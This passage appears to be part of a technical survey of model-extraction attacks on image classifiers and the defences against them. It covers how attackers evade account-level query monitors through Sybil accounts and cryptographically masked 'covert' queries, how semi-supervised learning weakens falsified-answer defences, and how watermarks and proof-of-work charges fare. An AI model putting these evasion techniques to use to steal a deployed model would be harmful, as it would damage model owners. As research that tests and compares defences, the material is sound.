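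Defences that monitor accounts are generally vulnerable to a *Sybil attack*, in which the attacker splits queries among many accounts. *D-ADD* argues that this would be expensive because it would take thousands of accounts to send the 6 million queries that Knockoff Nets needs, or the 20 million that data-free attacks need. But the paper's own Knockoff Nets attack on CIFAR-10 used only 50,000 queries. If a new account could send ten out-of-distribution queries before it looked suspicious, those 50,000 would still take 5,000 accounts. An attacker with in-distribution images needs extra accounts only to hide the volume, and could send 4,000 queries from 40 accounts at 100 each.

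Atli and colleagues' detector avoids this problem because it treats each query separately, so an attacker with foreign photographs gains nothing by opening more accounts. They consider making Sybil attacks too expensive by charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, but this would also shut out honest customers who can't afford it. They conclude that identity checks and limits on the rate of queries would only slow an attacker down. With semi-supervised learning, an attacker may need so few queries that a rate limit would cause little delay.

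### Queries that no monitor can tell apart

Canetti and Karchmer (2021) prove in *Covert Learning* that, for some models, no monitor can always recognise extraction, even with access to every query from every account. The proof assumes that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

The problem is *learning parity with noise*. Suppose a secret rule outputs whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Given many random strings and the rule's outputs, the positions are easy to work out. If a small share of the outputs are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient way to find the positions.

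Canetti and Karchmer use this to disguise queries. Suppose the victim is itself such a parity rule on four bits, and the attacker wants its answer for 1000. The attacker first queries two random strings, 0110 and 1011, and adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, to get the mask 1101. The attacker then adds the mask to 1000 and queries the result, 0101. Because parities add up in the same way as the strings, adding the victim's answers to all three queries gives its answer for 1000, even though the attacker never sent 1000.

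An observer could detect the masking if it used only two random strings, so the real method combines many strings according to a secret key and flips a few bits of the result at random. An observer without the key would have to solve the hard problem to tell the masked queries from random strings. The flipped bits make some answers unreliable, but the attacker can allow for that.

Canetti and Karchmer extend the method to decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it. An efficient observer who sees all the queries and answers learns no more than it would from random examples of the model's behaviour, but the attacker, who has the key, can reconstruct a good approximation of the tree. They point out that this raises doubts about defences that monitor queries. If a service lets honest customers send random inputs, no efficient monitor can reliably tell those customers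 from this attacker, however many accounts it watches together.

The proof has little direct bearing on image classifiers because it concerns strings of random bits. The image equivalent would be random noise, which no honest customer sends and a service could refuse. The proof matters more for a model whose inputs are yes-or-no facts that can occur in almost any combination. An attacker with in-distribution photographs also doesn't need cryptography, because the queries are already ordinary.

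Canetti and Karchmer also deal with an observer who alters the answers. Their learner starts with some examples whose true answers it knows and mixes them with its other queries. The observer can't tell which queries are tests, so it can't answer those honestly and lie about the rest. Someone extracting an image classifier could do something similar with 100 hand-labelled photographs. A victim model with 95% accuracy would get about 5 of them wrong. If the service falsified a tenth of its answers, about 15 would come back wrong, and the attacker would know to distrust the other labels.

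## What semi-supervised learning does to altered or withheld answers

Semi-supervised learning could weaken output-based defences in three ways. The attacker needs fewer answers, so query limits restrict the attack less and alarms have fewer queries to analyse. Hard labels are enough, so hiding the probabilities does little to hinder the attacker. Most of the training signal comes from images the owner never sees, which may outweigh some false labels. Experiments support the first two claims fairly directly, at least for tasks with few classes, but the evidence about false labels is mostly indirect. The advantages also conflict, because an attacker who requests few answers has little to check a suspicious one against.

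### Fewer answers

Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch attack on CIFAR-10 worked well with as few as 250 queries. If a service allowed each customer 1,000 queries a day, 250 would use a quarter of one day's allowance, while 4,000 would take four days and 50,000 would take 50. A limit low enough to obstruct the attack would also stop many ordinary customers, and a query-counting alarm sensitive enough to detect it would flag them too.

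The saving extends beyond photographs. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked models that classify items partly by the links between them. On a network of physics researchers, their substitute reached 91% accuracy with 100 queries. They report that the best earlier method needed about 5,000 for a similar result.

Gains against commercial services have been smaller. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (2023), MixMatch raised fidelity by about 1% against a Microsoft service and about 5% against an Amazon one. The paper notes that such services often run far more complex models, trained on millions of images.

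If a defence falsifies a fixed share of answers, an attacker who needs fewer answers still gets the same proportion of false ones. When a tenth are false, the attacker gets about 25 false labels in 250, or 5,000 in 50,000.

### Hard labels

People label images with class names rather than probabilities, so the usual tests of semi-supervised learning already use hard labels. FixMatch's 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 human labels is evidence that an attacker can do without probabilities. If the unlabelled images form clear groups, training the substitute mainly requires a class name for each group. MixMatch generates its own soft labels for the unlabelled images.

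*Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (Sanyal, Hung and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an actual extraction. The attacker held CIFAR-10's training images without labels, sent 4,000 of them to the victim and received only hard labels. MixMatch produced a substitute with 92.0% accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker, who received probabilities for the same number of queries, reached 93.3%. The two studies used different victim and substitute models, so this small gap may not come from receiving hard labels instead of probabilities.

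Chen and colleagues tried a different semi-supervised attack, S4L, which adds a label-free loss, such as the rotation loss, to training on the victim's answers. Withholding the probabilities reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.2% to 84.0%.

These extraction tests had only ten classes. FixMatch reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 human labels. This suggests that hard labels can also work with a hundred classes, but the attacker would then need about a hundred labels per class.

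Semi-supervised learning may leave an attacker doing reconnaissance worse off. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* found that MixMatch made substitutes agree less with the victim on adversarial examples, although it raised ordinary fidelity. In one comparison, the basic attack did 2.9% better on this measure. The paper's explanation is that MixMatch blends images, which smooths the boundaries between classes, where adversarial examples lie.

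### Learning from partly false labels

Random false labels partly cancel out because they are spread across the wrong classes. Suppose a service with ten classes gives a random wrong label to a fifth of 1,000 cat photographs. About 800 labels are "cat", and each of the other nine classes gets about 22. "Cat" remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are false. If every false label is "dog", "cat" is no longer the most common label once half are false.

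False labels also increase the number of labels the attacker needs. Angluin and Laird analysed random errors in the 1980s, in work that *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits with inspiring semi-supervised methods. For a two-class task in which a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong at random, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

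That is about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong, 4 times when 25% are wrong and 25 times when 40% are wrong.

A large neural network can spoil this by memorising the false labels. But networks tend to learn general patterns before memorising exceptions, so early in training a false label usually has a higher loss than a correct one. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses this difference to find suspect labels, which it then treats as missing.

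DivideMix trains two networks. After a short warm-up on all the labels, it fits two bell curves to the images' losses, one for low losses and one for high. It calculates $w$, the probability that an image belongs to the low-loss curve. If $w$ is at least 0.5, the image usually keeps its label. Otherwise, DivideMix discards the label and keeps the image as unlabelled. Each network sorts the images for the other, which makes a network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

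Both networks then train with a version of MixMatch. For an image that kept its label $y$, the method mixes the label with the network's own average prediction $p$:

$$\bar y = w\,y+(1-w)\,p$$

Suppose a service labels a picture of a cat "truck", and the network assigns the picture probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. If $w$ is 0.1, the networks discard the label and predict a new one. If $w$ is 0.6, the label becomes 0.60 truck, 0.36 cat and 0.04 dog, so the false answer still does some harm.

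Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, with all 50,000 training images labelled. They changed some of the labels, either at random or systematically to a similar class. For example, they relabelled some deer as horses and swapped some cat and dog labels.

| Labels changed | Ordinary training | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | 82.7% | 95.7% |
| 50%, at random | 57.9% | 94.4% |
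| 80%, at random | 26.1% | 92.9% |
| 90%, at random | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| 40%, similar classes | 72.3% | 92.1% |

The results for random replacement slightly overstate how well extraction tolerates wrong labels. A random replacement could be the right class, so changing 80% of the labels made only about 72% wrong. In another test, where every replacement was wrong, changing 80% reduced accuracy to 79.8%.

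Even so, an attacker with the training images and 50,000 queries could probably build a good substitute from a service that gave random answers half the time, though customers would stop using a service that unreliable. With half the labels replaced, about 27,500 were still correct, whereas an attacker who sends 250 queries and gets 10% false answers has only 225 correct labels. DivideMix's results show how large a share of false labels training can tolerate when labels are plentiful, but not how much it can tolerate when they are scarce.

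A simpler approach is to learn from the images before using any labels. Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, trained a network with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 images, then trained it in the ordinary way on partly false labels without filtering out the false ones. They compared it with networks that started from random weights or from public ImageNet weights.

| False labels, at random | Random weights | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on CIFAR-10's images |
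|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

The public weights were as useful as images from the right domain when few labels were false, but when 80% were false, the network that had learned from CIFAR-10's images was over 23 points better. In-distribution images may therefore matter most to an attacker when the service falsifies many of its answers, though no service could falsify 80% of them for every user.

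Human labelling errors did more damage than random ones. People tend to confuse similar classes, so their errors don't cancel out as well. With about 40% human errors in the labels, the SimCLR network scored 78.7%, four points lower than with 40% random errors. With about 10% human errors, it scored 85.5%, slightly lower than with 20% random errors. Pre-training was shorter in these tests, but Szczecina and colleagues found that most of its benefit came early.

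### How one false label spreads

With 250 queries on CIFAR-10, an attacker has about 25 labels and 5,000 images per class, so each label has to represent 200 images.

Suppose the 5,000 cat images fall into 25 kinds, with 200 images and one label in each. If the service labels one cat "dog", the substitute begins to classify the most similar images as dogs. Once it is confident about them, its predictions become pseudo-labels, which train it to classify the next most similar images as dogs too. Eventually, one false answer causes all 200 images of that kind to be labelled "dog". In supervised training with all 5,000 cats labelled, the same answer would add only one false label.

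Now suppose there are only five kinds of cat picture, each with 1,000 images and five labels. If one of a kind's labels is false, the other four outvote it, and it may do no harm. If 10% of all answers are false at random, three or more of a kind's five labels are false less than 1% of the time, so on average fewer than 50 of the 5,000 images get the wrong class. With one label per kind, the average is 500.

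An owner can do better by coordinating the false answers. If the service falsely answers "dog" three out of five times for one kind of cat, only 12% of the cat labels are false, but 20% of the cats get the wrong class.

In this simplified picture there is a limit to that advantage. A kind of picture can get the wrong class only if at least half of its labels are false. If the service falsifies a share $\delta$ of its answers, and the attacker sends the same mix of images as normal users, then

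$$\text{expected share of images misled by false answers}\;\le\;2\delta$$

This follows from Markov's inequality. If false labels make up a share $q$ of a kind's labels on average, the chance that they make up half or more is at most $2q$. The bound holds for any number of labels, as long as each kind has at least one. If the owner is willing to give false answers to 1% of users' queries, the attacker should expect to lose no more than about two percentage points.

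Real networks can do worse than this because a label doesn't have to stop at the edge of its own kind. Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2022), in *Barely-Supervised Learning*, call the problem *error drift*. For an unlabelled image $u$ with true class $y$, they consider the chance that the network confidently gives it a wrong pseudo-label. In the notation used for FixMatch, this is

$$\Pr_a\Big[\max_k \hat f(a(u))_k\ge\theta\ \text{ and }\ c(u)\ne y\Big]$$

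Training on a wrong pseudo-label makes the network at least as likely as before to repeat the mistake, and the error can then spread to similar images. Raising the threshold $\theta$ blocks more errors but leaves fewer images to learn from.

Pseudo-labels can go badly wrong even when nobody has falsified anything. Lucas and colleagues trained FixMatch on STL-10 with four correct labels per class. With the confidence threshold at 0.95, wrong pseudo-labels accumulated and the share of correct ones began to fall. At 0.995, most images got no pseudo-label. Accuracy rose from 35.8% with FixMatch to 64.2% when they chose pseudo-labels more carefully and had the network learn from groups of similar images wherever it wasn't confident.

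In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) added a chain of unlabelled images that changed gradually from a correctly labelled picture into a picture of something else. The label spread along the chain until the network wrongly applied it to the last image. The added images made up only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and the more accurate learning methods were more vulnerable to the attack. The owner of a victim model normally can't use this as a defence, because they can't add images to the attacker's collection. But the result suggests that the methods that use unlabelled images best may also spread a false answer furthest.

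Martí i Rabadán, Bujwid and colleagues (2022), in *An analysis of over-sampling labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch*, found that some true labels need to stay in training to stop errors from accumulating. Most semi-supervised methods train the network on each labelled image far more often than on each unlabelled one. With 250 labelled images and 64 of them in each batch, for instance, each one comes up about every four batches. If the service has falsified some of the labels, the network trains on those as often as on the correct ones.

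Filtering is harder with so few labels. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, found that DivideMix and similar methods did poorly when labels were both scarce and noisy. They had more success with simple classifiers trained on features that a network had learned from unlabelled images. One of their filters trains several such classifiers on different parts of the labelled set, and rejects a label if fewer than half of them predict it. Another uses how easily a classifier fits each label early in training. It worked on CIFAR-100 with as few as two correct labels per class.

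After rejecting a label, Shafir and colleagues ask about a similar image rather than the same one, because an annotator is likely to repeat a mistake. The same tactic would suit an attacker facing a service that always returns the same false answer for the same image. The tactic needs a good supply of in-distribution images, both to learn the features and to find the replacements.

These filters check for labels that disagree with their neighbours, so they can miss false answers that are coordinated. If a service labels every white cat a dog, for example, the labels on white cats all agree. Shafran and colleagues' benchmark defence works somewhat like this, since it tends to give similar queries the same false class. However, customers with white cats would get the same wrong answer every time, and an attacker could notice the pattern by labelling a few photographs by hand, at least when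 the classes are everyday ones.

### Tests of label-efficient attacks

Sanyal and colleagues' other experiments show how MixMatch handles answers that are unreliable but not deliberately falsified. Their service holds 12 CIFAR-10 models that differ in speed and accuracy. A customer states a minimum accuracy and a maximum delay, and the service randomly picks a model that meets both. An attacker who wants to copy one model may therefore get many answers from weaker ones.

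The attacker had 4,000 queries and could use some of them to work out which requests would reach the intended victim. As a defence, the service added random noise to each customer's stated requirements; a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. The table gives the substitutes' accuracy.

| Source of the answers | Small victim | Medium victim | Large victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | 67.3% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
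| Any model that is fast enough | 60.1% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Requests aimed at the victim | 66.3% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| The same, with noise at $\varepsilon=50$ | 65.2% | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| The same, with noise at $\varepsilon=10$ | 63.0% | 77.7% | 90.9% |

The medium victim best supports the idea that unlabelled images can outweigh wrong answers. Sanyal and colleagues describe it as less than 80% accurate, yet the substitute whose only labels were the victim's answers reached 89.0%, so MixMatch evidently corrected many of the victim's mistakes. That accuracy helps a thief, but the substitute agreed with the victim on only 78.5% of test images, which is poor for reconnaissance.

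Answers from a mixture of models lowered accuracy much more, by 16 points for the medium victim and 11 for the large one. Weaker models probably fail on similar images, so their mistakes would reinforce one another. Sanyal and colleagues don't report how many of the 4,000 labels were wrong, and the victims may have been more accurate on the training images used as queries than on new ones. It is therefore hard to say how many wrong labels MixMatch can tolerate.

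The noise defence lowered the attacker's score by only about 2.5 points at $\varepsilon=50$, the setting recommended for the medium victim. It had almost no effect on attacks against the large victim at any setting, because the other models that answered were also accurate.

Podhajski and colleagues deliberately falsified answers in their tests on graph models. The service returned only hard labels and flipped 10% of them at random. With 100 queries, their attack lost 0.5 to 4.3 points of accuracy across five datasets of linked items. A whole network trained on the same number of answers lost 18 points on one dataset and 13 on another, and changed by less than a point on the rest.

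That attack uses unlabelled items only to choose its queries, so it isn't semi-supervised in the usual sense. It keeps the substitute's main layers at their random starting weights and trains only a small final part on the victim's answers. This works because the main layers combine each item's features with those of its neighbours.

A second version comes closer, because it first trains those layers on the whole graph without labels. But it uses no pseudo-labels and has only ten queries, so on average one answer is false. On PubMed, a network of medical papers in three classes, flipping labels lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 57.2%. With randomly chosen queries, accuracy fell by 14 points on one citation network and 11 on another, and rose by 3 on a third. These are averages of three runs, and some of them varied by more than ten points either way. The results are consistent with the concern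 that a single false answer matters a lot when there are very few answers, but they are too noisy to show how much.

Chen and colleagues' S4L attack on CIFAR-10 is the most direct test of the defences described earlier. Prediction poisoning reduced the substitute's accuracy from 86.2% to 80.2%, and Adaptive Misinformation reduced it to 82.1%. ModelGuard-W reduced it further, to 70.7%, but it leaves the top class unchanged, so an attacker who kept only the top class should get back to about 84%.

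Chen and colleagues' own defence, QUEEN, reduced the substitute's accuracy to 10.0%, which is no better than guessing. This counts against the claim that semi-supervised attackers defeat output-based defences in general. But QUEEN responds to a series of queries, so an attacker who sent only a few hundred would give it less to react to. The attack also appears to use Knockoff Nets queries, which normally come from other datasets, and its semi-supervised method, S4L, doesn't spread pseudo-labels.

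Some attackers also try to recover the original answers before training on them, as several did in Tang and colleagues' tests. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calls these attacks adaptive. Recovery and semi-supervised learning are separate techniques, so an attacker could use both.

Nobody seems to have published a test of MixMatch or FixMatch, with a few hundred in-distribution queries, against prediction poisoning or Adaptive Misinformation, so the claim that such an attacker would get past these defences is an inference. It is fairly safe for Adaptive Misinformation, which gives real answers whenever the victim model is confident, and for versions of prediction poisoning that keep the top class. It is much less certain for a defence that changes the top class in a coordinated way, because nobody appears to have measured how far those false answers would spread.

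## Defences that do not rely on unusual queries

Most of the defences described so far work best when an attacker's queries differ from those of ordinary customers. Some researchers have tried defences that do not depend on this difference. They train a model that is hard to imitate, limit how much an account can learn about each class, require users to do some computation to get answers, or look for evidence of theft afterwards.

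### Training a model that is hard to imitate

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that attackers can now collect public data much like the victim's, so the owner has to treat all queries alike. Their defence replaces the victim $f$ with another model $d$, which should agree with the victim on users' inputs but be hard for an attacker to copy. They measure the agreement between two models $g$ and $h$ as

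$$U(g,h;P)=1-\frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\mathcal{L}\big(g(x),h(x)\big)$$

where $P$ is the distribution of users' inputs and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that never exceeds $B$. If the attacker's queries come from a distribution $Q$, the owner solves

$$\max_{d}\;\big[\,U(f,d;P)-\lambda\,U(\hat f,f;Q)\,\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \hat f=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathcal{L}\big(g(x),d(x)\big)$$

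The problem has two levels. On the inner level, the attacker trains the substitute $\hat f$ to copy $d$. On the outer level, the owner chooses $d$ knowing that the attacker will do this. The parameter $\lambda$ is the weight the owner gives to preventing theft.

Under this objective, the owner can do little against an attacker who sends the same inputs as users. Suppose $Q=P$, the loss is symmetric, and the substitute copies $d$ perfectly. Then $\hat f=d$, and the objective becomes $(1-\lambda)\,U(f,d;P)$. Cheng and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.1, so the best choice is to make $d$ identical to the victim, which provides no defence. The owner can gain only if the substitute copies $d$ imperfectly, perhaps because the attacker has few queries or a different kind of network.

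The owner doesn't know $Q$, so they train $d$ against a simulated attacker who sends cropped, flipped, distorted and recoloured copies of the victim's training images. The owner first trains the simulated substitute for some steps to copy $d$. They then train $d$ for one step to keep it close to the victim on the unaltered images and move it away from the substitute on the altered ones. The owner trains three such models with different architectures and returns the average of their probabilities.

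Cheng and colleagues tested the defence against DFME, DFMS (a data-free attack that uses hard labels), and Knockoff Nets. The table shows the substitutes' accuracy.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, no defence | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, soft labels | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| DFMS, hard labels | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

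The defence was much less effective against the attack that used hard labels. Two of the three attacks send generated images, so only Knockoff Nets could test an attacker with in-distribution data. Cheng and colleagues describe its queries as similar to the victim's training data but don't name the dataset. Their comparison results for an older defence, EDM, on digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are identical to those in *D-ADD*, where the attacker queried the digit classifier with pictures of clothing and each CIFAR classifier with images from the other CIFAR collection. The Knockoff Nets attacker in *MISLEADER* therefore probably also used images from a different dataset than the victim's.

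The tests did not include a semi-supervised attacker, but there is reason to expect that one would do well. The defended CIFAR-10 model classified 95.5% of test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for the original victim. An attacker who sent new CIFAR-10 images and kept only the top class would therefore get labels at least as accurate as the original victim's. MixMatch also alters images, but only on the attacker's own computer, so the altered images are never sent to the defended model.

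Cheng and colleagues prove a theorem for the case $Q=P$. It bounds how far the objective's value on a finite sample can differ from its value on the whole distribution, but doesn't show that the value is good for the owner.

### Limiting what an account learns about each class

Chen and colleagues' defence, QUEEN, treats typical images as the most sensitive. When they trained digit classifiers on different parts of the training set, images close to the centre of their class produced better classifiers than images far from it.

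The owner uses the victim's inner layers and a small extra network to place every training image on a two-dimensional map. For each class, the owner finds the centre $c$ and the average distance $\bar d$ of the class's images from it. The circle of radius $\bar d$ around the centre is the sensitive region. A query at position $z$ inside it gets a sensitivity $s$, and the account builds up a total $S$ for the class:

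$$s=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert-\bar d}{\bar d}\right)\qquad\qquad S=\frac{r^2}{\bar d^{\,2}}\sum s^2$$

Here erfc is the complementary error function, and $s$ is about 0.92 at the centre and 0.5 at the edge. Each query covers a patch of radius $r$, and a query within $r$ of an earlier one adds nothing. The account gets real answers in the region until $S$ passes a threshold.

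After that, the service returns answers meant to reverse the substitute's training. The owner uses several networks trained on parts of the data to estimate the substitute's current probabilities, $\hat p$. The label $2\hat p-y$ then pushes the substitute's scores in exactly the opposite direction to the real answer $y$. In the earlier example, the real answer was 0.58 cat, 0.27 dog, 0.14 frog and 0.01 truck. If the substitute gives each class 0.25, the formula gives −0.08, 0.23, 0.36 and 0.49. Probabilities can't be negative, so the service sends the valid answer closest in direction, about 0.00 cat, 0.21 dog, 0.33 frog and 0.45 truck.

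For queries outside the sensitive region, the service distorts the probabilities but keeps the top class.

Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN against Knockoff Nets and against attacks that use altered copies of 1,000 seed images. The images came from Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet, so the attackers had no data from the victim's own source. On CIFAR-10, QUEEN reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets substitute trained on the full answers from 87.4% to 10.0%. But an attacker who kept only the top class still reached 81.2%, compared with 83.8% without a defence. Users lost about as much accuracy as this attacker, 2.7 points. On bird images, this attacker lost 3.2 points and users lost 1.7.

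QUEEN's success against S4L may not show that it works against semi-supervised learning. Chen and colleagues cite Jagielski and colleagues for this attack but describe it as averaging the victim model's outputs for several altered copies of each image, a method that uses no unlabelled images.

An attacker with a few hundred in-distribution images might never reach the threshold. Suppose $r$ is a twentieth of $\bar d$. With the threshold of 0.2 that Chen and colleagues used, an account could send roughly 95 to 320 well-spaced images of a class before receiving false answers. An attacker with 250 queries for ten classes would send about 25 per class. The victim would return its real top class for all of them, whether or not they fell inside the region.

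An attacker who sent tens of thousands of typical images would trigger many more false answers, but so would a busy customer. Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on how many real answers the owner can safely give. They base it on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a model's measured error is likely to be from its true error. The inequality doesn't bound how accurate a substitute can become with that many answers, especially if the substitute also learns from unlabelled images.

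### Allowing for customers with different pictures

D-ADD, which compares an account's recent queries with the training data, does rely on attackers' queries being unusual on average. It differs from older detectors in allowing customers' queries to be unusual too. Before scoring a query, it moves the query's features $z$ towards the centres $\mu_c$ of the classes that the victim thinks likely:

$$z'=z+\alpha\sum_{c}p_c^2\,(\mu_c-z)$$

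where $p_c$ is the victim's probability for class $c$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a photograph that the victim rates 97% cat moves nearly halfway to the centre of the cat images, even if an unfamiliar camera took it. A photograph that gets 10% for each of ten classes moves only a twentieth of the way towards the average of their centres, so it still looks foreign. (A second version of the formula in the paper leaves out the square, which would move both photographs equally far.)

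On CIFAR-100, the adjustment cut the pass rate for foreign queries from over 30% to under 5%, with the threshold set to pass 95% of normal queries. The adjustment should also help an attacker whose photographs show the right classes but come from another source, because the victim model will classify many of them with high confidence.

The tests covered Knockoff Nets, DFME and DFMS. D-ADD returns random labels, so it also works against hard-label attacks. It reduced the accuracy of DFMS on CIFAR-10 from 89.0% to 10.2%. None of the attackers used semi-supervised learning, and the paper assumes that attackers have little or no in-distribution data.

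That assumption also affects the paper's test of attackers who mix normal and foreign queries. The substitute reached 36.3% with 500 CIFAR-10 images alone, and adding CIFAR-100 images raised that to 87.4% without a defence, so the attacker had a strong reason to send the foreign images that D-ADD detects. An attacker with a large unlabelled pool doesn't need foreign images, because MixMatch can do about as well with only 250 in-distribution queries.

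### Charging for answers in computing time

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) leaves the answers unchanged but makes customers solve a puzzle before they can read them. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer looks for an ending that makes a hash of the whole string begin with $k$ zeros. A hash is a scrambled summary that nobody can predict without computing it, so the search takes $2^k$ attempts on average, and each extra zero doubles that number. The server can check the result by computing one hash.

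The owner sets $k$ according to how much information the account seems to have extracted. To estimate this, Dziedzic and colleagues split the training data among many "teacher" networks, 50 for CIFAR-10, and let them vote on each query. If class $i^*$ gets the most votes and $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, they use

$$q=\frac12\sum_{i\ne i^*}\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

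which bounds the chance that random noise of size $\sigma$ would change the winner. With $\sigma=2$, a vote of 50 to 0 gives practically zero, and a vote of 27 to 23 gives about 0.08. A close vote counts as a larger leak because the answer depends more on individual training examples. The method comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much answers reveal about the data behind them.

The server adds up the cost of an account's queries and compares it with the total expected from a normal user after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzles grows exponentially with the difference.

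Unlike the other defences in this section, this one has been tested directly against MixMatch. The CIFAR-10 results include the accuracy of a substitute trained in the ordinary way on the answers to a normal user's queries, which are random in-distribution images.

| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch attacker | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
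| Normal user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Altered copies of a few images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 200 seconds | 30.5% |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 23.9 hours | 87.8% |
| DFME | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles added about 24% to the MixMatch attacker's time and 23% to the normal user's, but they made the Knockoff Nets attack take more than 160 times as long. MixMatch produced the best substitute in the table, and it faced no more puzzle work per query than a normal user because its queries were the same kind of image.

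The MixMatch accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the attacker may have trained on some of the images used to measure it. Dziedzic and colleagues say that the attacker drew 8,000 queries and 8,000 further unlabelled images from CIFAR-10's test set. That set has only 10,000 images, so some of the unlabelled images must also have been used as queries or to measure accuracy. This doesn't affect the charge, which depends only on the queries.

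With 250 queries, the MixMatch attacker's time rose from 1.80 to 2.24 seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues gave this attacker only as many unlabelled images as queries, and the substitute reached 70.4%. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker had the whole training set without labels and reached 88.0% with the same number of queries. The added time would be 0.44 seconds for both attackers, since unlabelled images that stay on the attacker's computer add no delay.

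Requiring more computing per query from everyone wouldn't solve this. If every answer took ten seconds of computing, the attacker with 250 queries would need 42 minutes, and a customer with 9,000 would need 25 hours. Legitimate customers would do most of the extra computing.

Some attackers with foreign photographs might avoid the delay too. Dziedzic and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the estimates the owner uses to set the delay for each ImageNet photograph, and who chose the photographs with the lowest estimates. Against a classifier of house numbers, 25,000 such queries took 254 seconds, compared with 257 for a normal user and nearly three days for randomly chosen photographs. The substitute reached 88.3%, about four points less than with random choice. On CIFAR-10 the same tactic only halved the time. A real attacker probably wouldn't know the estimates, but the result suggests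 that the delay depends on how clearly the victim's teachers agree, which is an imperfect guide to whether a photograph is foreign.

### Marks that a copy might inherit

An owner who can't prevent theft might still be able to prove it. A *watermark* is an odd behaviour that the owner plants in the victim, such as labelling any image with a particular pattern as a truck. If a rival's model does the same, the rival probably copied the victim. A watermark can deter a thief who plans to sell the substitute, but not one who keeps it private or uses it for reconnaissance, because the owner has to query the suspect model to find the watermark.

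Extraction makes watermarking difficult because the attacker doesn't know the watermark pattern and never queries images that contain it. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) addresses this by training the victim to represent marked and ordinary images in similar ways, so that a substitute learns both together. *MEA-Defender* (2024) uses marks made by joining parts of ordinary images. *Neural Honeytrace* explains that such marks can reach a substitute because ordinary images that slightly resemble the marked ones get a slightly higher probability for the marked class, and the substitute learns that trend.

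Neural Honeytrace adds the trend to the answers directly, without retraining the victim. If $s$ is a query's similarity to the marked images, between 0 and 1, the service mixes the victim's raw scores $\ell$ with typical scores $\ell^*$ for the marked class:

$$\ell'=(1-s^{a})\,\ell+s^{a}\,\ell^*$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. It also switches some answers to the marked class at random, more often for similar images. This lets the mark pass through hard labels, since an attacker who collects many answers also collects the pattern in how often they change.

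If the victim is at least 95% confident, the service first replaces $s$ with $s^2$, which weakens the mark. With $a=2$ and $s=0.5$, the marked class's share of the mixture falls from 25% to about 6%. The paper justifies this by assuming that attackers probably lack the victim's training data. An attacker who has that data therefore gets a weaker mark.

The experiments show the effect. The paper counts how often a marked image makes the substitute give the marked class. This was 65.0% when the attacker queried a CIFAR-10 victim with Tiny-ImageNet and 29.2% when the attacker used CIFAR-10's own training data. With only hard labels, the second figure fell to 22.2%. By the paper's formula, an owner who wants a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 needs

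$$N=\frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2}+Z_\beta)^2}{w^2}\approx\frac{77}{w^2}$$

queries to the suspect model, where $w$ is the mark's success rate and the owner accepts a 1% chance of missing a theft. That is about 180 queries at 65.0%, 900 at 29.2% and 1,600 at 22.2%. So the mark survives, but proving it takes more queries.

*Neural Honeytrace* also tests S4L, here in its semi-supervised form. The table shows the success rates of four marks when the attacker queried with images from other collections. One of them, DAWN, gives false labels to a few queries, records them and later checks whether a suspect model repeats the false labels.

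| Watermark | CIFAR-10, basic attack | CIFAR-10, S4L | Birds, basic attack | Birds, S4L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| Entangled watermarks | 39.9% | 9.6% | 50.4% | 40.2% |
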